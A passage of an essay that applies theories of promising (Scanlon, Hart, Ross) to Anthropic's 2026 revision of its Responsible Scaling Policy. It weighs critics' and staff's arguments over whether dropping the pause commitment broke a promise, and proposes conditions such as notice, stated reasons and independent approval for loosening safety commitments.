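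Scanlon's account bases the duty to keep a promise on the expectations the promise creates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the RSP, so on this account Anthropic owed him less than it owed people who believed it. On Hart's account, a promise gives its recipient authority over the promised act, and this seems to hold even if the recipient doesn't expect the promisor to keep it. A company should not owe less to the people who doubted it, so Hart's account seems better on this point. But it requires the promise to have a recipient, and it is hard to say who that is for a safety framework.

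| Possible recipient | How they might have relied on the framework | Would their consent be enough to release the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Took a job or stayed in one | Only for what it owes them, and many own shares |
| Investors | Bought shares because the company seemed careful | No, since they may profit while others bear the risk |
| Regulators | Accepted voluntary rules instead of pressing for laws | Perhaps, if a legislature had authorised them to give it |
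| Rival developers | Adopted similar limits | No, since they may want looser standards for themselves |
| The public | Worried less, or did not campaign for regulation | Yes, but nobody can ask everyone |

The groups that could most easily consent to release a developer from its safety framework often stand to gain from doing so, while most people at risk have probably never heard of the framework. On Scanlon's account, the developer may therefore have promised those people nothing. But people have a duty not to impose serious risks on strangers, whatever they have promised, so a developer that releases itself from its framework still has that duty.

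### The dispute over the 2026 revision

Habryka made his complaint in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the revision. He reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them. Some had also said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

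Habryka quoted a written exchange from before the revision, in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. In 2026, Hubinger said he had been describing what the text required, not predicting whether Anthropic would change it. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share her private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them.

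Habryka has the stronger argument, because someone who asks when a company will pause wants to know what it will actually do. Hubinger does seem to have believed what he wrote. Mowshowitz reports that Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point, and that Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, the market probability was about zero.

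A commenter called aysja made the claim about reliance, arguing that dropping the pause broke a meaningful promise that many people had relied on, including in career decisions. Aysja said people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. Aysja also cited a line in the first RSP to the effect that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models from Anthropic.

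Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. He could not recall coming across such a case himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and that the text had always included language about rivals that did not make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

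The granddaughter in *Ricketts v. Scothorn* could say who had made the promise, what he had promised and which job she had given up. None of the critics described a case in that much detail. Habryka came closest. He recalled warning people who wanted America to stay ahead of China in AI that China would steal the most powerful models, and they had answered that Anthropic was committed to preventing this. He thought the commitment had led some of these people into serious strategic mistakes, but he didn't name anyone.

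Habryka also estimated that about 60 percent of the talent and funding in AI safety had gone into plans built on evaluations and conditional commitments. Karnofsky answered that evaluations had attracted people before anyone proposed such commitments, and that evaluations have other uses. Habryka then agreed that he had overstated some of his figures, and estimated that the RSP had driven perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the work at Anthropic.

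The shortage of named cases does not show that few people relied on the policy. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the RSP now has colleagues and probably shares there, which are good reasons not to complain in public. Some of the better evidence comes from an Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, asked whether Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas answered that the RSP had definitely played some role in recruitment, though he thought the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI had mattered more.

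Thomas disputed the point about regulation, since the company had hoped its example would make if-then rules easier to pass into law. He also thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's words out of context. But he accepted the broader criticism, writing that the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and said he shared the blame.

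Amodei describes recruits who joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, but these cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in may name such a practice even if it didn't influence them.

On this evidence, Anthropic probably failed to take enough care over the expectations it created. Whether it also broke promises in Scanlon's stricter sense depends on what particular employees told particular people, and most of those conversations were private. Williams and Freund similarly thought Anthropic had made the pause commitment appear binding and had failed to correct that impression, and that people might reasonably trust its new commitments less. They largely accepted its reasons for the change, and thought it could rebuild trust only by following through on the new policy.

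Anthropic also had time to correct the impression. Thomas recalled that in January 2025 staff could read early discussion of a policy like the new one, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change the next month. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic published a version of the RSP that still described it as a "public commitment". By the time of the revision, Anthropic was calling it a "voluntary framework". The descriptions are compatible, but a job candidate would expect different things from each.

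Mowshowitz learned that the board had approved the new policy only shortly before its release, so until then it was a proposal. Anthropic could still have added one sentence to the May text saying that it was considering a major revision. Anyone who joined in the following nine months could then have taken this into account.

### Would the company of 2023 have agreed?

The earlier-self test (would the earlier self have agreed, knowing the new evidence but keeping its own values?) is easier to apply to a company than to Margo, because some of the people who wrote or defended the company's rule still work there. Thomas felt something like grief for the first RSP but thinks the new one is a substantial improvement, which is some evidence that the revision passes the test. However, employees like him have spent years at a company whose success may have made them rich, and this could have changed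 their values as well as their knowledge.

Some of what Anthropic learned was new. It had hoped that tests would show clearly when a model became dangerous, and they did not. Anthropic would have wanted to know this in 2023, but it might have taken the cautious course of rewriting the triggers and keeping the commitment to pause. Aysja argued that if nobody can measure the risk well, developers cannot know what is safe, which makes it more dangerous to abandon red lines.

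Competition is harder to count as new evidence, because the company foresaw careless rivals in 2023 and wrote an escape clause for them, limited to extreme emergencies. In this respect the company resembles a Margo who knew she might be happy and refused treatment anyway. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the environment would be for policy and coordination. This partly answers the objection, since a company can foresee a rare emergency without foreseeing that most of the industry will be careless.

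The difficulty of stopping state-backed hackers was news to some people but not to others. Habryka had told employees that Anthropic would not manage to stop them and would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Karnofsky, who was not yet at the company when it wrote the first RSP, had doubted that anyone could stop them if powerful AI arrived soon, but thought the goal was still worth starting with. By Habryka's account, many employees confidently expected to succeed. If so, they later learned how hard it was, though they could have learned this earlier by listening to their critics.

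None of this rules out commercial pressure. Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company would drop its promise to pause if it believed that falling behind would make the world less safe, but also if it mainly wanted revenue, and it could give Kaplan's explanation in either case. Outsiders therefore cannot infer the motive from the revision alone, and the decision-makers may not be sure of it themselves.

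A company's later actions are more informative. If competition is really the obstacle, the company should want laws that also bind its rivals, since these would let it be careful without falling behind. Soon after the revision, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to promote such laws than its own reasoning required. By November 2026, Amodei was asking for laws that would let regulators block training, and the company had postponed training its next model. These actions make it more plausible than it was in February that competition was the real reason for the revision.

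The next revision may be harder to judge. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic's stock market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, holding a model back could disappoint more people, so outsiders will have more reason to suspect commercial motives if the company loosens a commitment again.

### Whether to keep a commitment that does harm

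Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that commitments exist so that people can rely on them when the environment is unfavourable. If a developer may drop any commitment it later considers harmful, people are relying on its later judgement, which the commitment was meant to limit. That judgement is least trustworthy when the commitment is hard to keep.

Breaking a commitment also makes later agreements harder. If Calder has just seen Northmoor drop one commitment, it will trust the next one less, and Northmoor will then need better monitoring to keep Calder from cheating on a joint pause.

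The strongest reason to drop a harmful commitment is the interest of the people it was meant to protect. A nurse who has promised a family that a ward door will stay locked should open it in a fire. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, keeping its promise to pause could hurt the public. Scanlon's principle allows for a special justification, and this might be one. Unlike the fire, though, this harm is a predicted one, and the company predicting it is the one that would have to pause.

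Karnofsky also wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He would have pushed for a much less ambitious first RSP if he had expected people to treat it as unchangeable. A rule against ever dropping commitments could therefore lead developers to make vaguer ones. But a weak presumption against loosening seems reasonable, because developers gain more from loosening their rules than from tightening them.

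Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold Anthropic to account for breaking a promise. These views are consistent. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that someone who rightly breaks a promise, for example to help a person in distress, still owes something to the person they made it to.

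Whether a developer should drop a commitment also depends on how it does so. Suppose Northmoor has a bad rule that would do 2 units of harm to the world if kept, and its next promise will do 10 units of good if rivals believe it, which they are currently 80 percent likely to do. If Northmoor drops the rule without warning and that likelihood falls to 50 percent, the promise's expected benefit falls by 3 units. This is more than the harm avoided, so Northmoor would have done better to keep the rule. If it gives notice and good reasons, and the likelihood falls only to 70 percent, the expected benefit falls by 1 unit and dropping the rule is worthwhile.

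### Conditions both sides could accept

People who disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise or improved a policy could still agree on how a developer should release itself from a commitment.

| Condition | Why it matters | Anthropic's revision in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candour from the start about who can change the text | People can decide how far to rely on it | The text allowed revision, but employees often gave a firmer impression |
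| Notice | People who relied on it can object or change their plans | Staff could see similar drafts for at least three months, but the public had no comparable notice |
| Reasons | Outsiders can ask whether the earlier company would have agreed | Anthropic and Karnofsky explained the main changes at length, but not every change |
| Approval by someone without a stake | Someone checks whether the reasons are excuses | The board approved it, and did not need the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent |

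Of these, candour is the easiest for a developer writing a new framework. After the revision, Habryka and Mowshowitz objected when Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" to future reports on its internal models, and preferred to say that it intends to publish them. Changing the verb would help a little, but readers would learn more if the developer stated the terms of each commitment, including how it can be changed. Northmoor could write, "We will test for thirty days. Our board can change this rule with ninety days' notice." A job candidate would then know what she was relying on, and a recruiter could not honestly tell her that the commitment was any firmer.

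Anthropic keeps a public archive of former goals from its safety roadmap, showing each goal's original wording, the date Anthropic set it and its target date. It could archive each commitment it drops in the same way and add the reason. It could also have offered to help people who had relied on the pause, for example by letting employees who joined because of it leave on generous terms. Scanlon's duty to prevent losses tends to support an offer of this kind, and Ross's duty to make amends would support one even if the revision was right.

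Candour, notice and reasons mainly help people who were paying attention. Someone who has never heard of the RSP cannot object during a notice period, however long it is. Requiring approval from someone with nothing to gain can protect her too, if the approver can refuse. Anthropic could therefore require the Trust's consent before it weakens a commitment. The Trust is better prepared for this than it was in February, because Anthropic has had to brief it regularly since April.

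The Trust should not be able to block every change, since some old rules will turn out to be mistakes. Chatziathanasiou's *Constitutions as Chains* recommends constitutional limits and amendment rules that are not overly restrictive, and treats which approach works best as an empirical question. Its legal examples come from Germany, where two thirds of each chamber of parliament can amend most of the constitution, but nobody can amend a few basic principles. A developer could similarly let its board change most rules alone, but require the Trust's consent to change the few that protect people outside the company from catastrophe.
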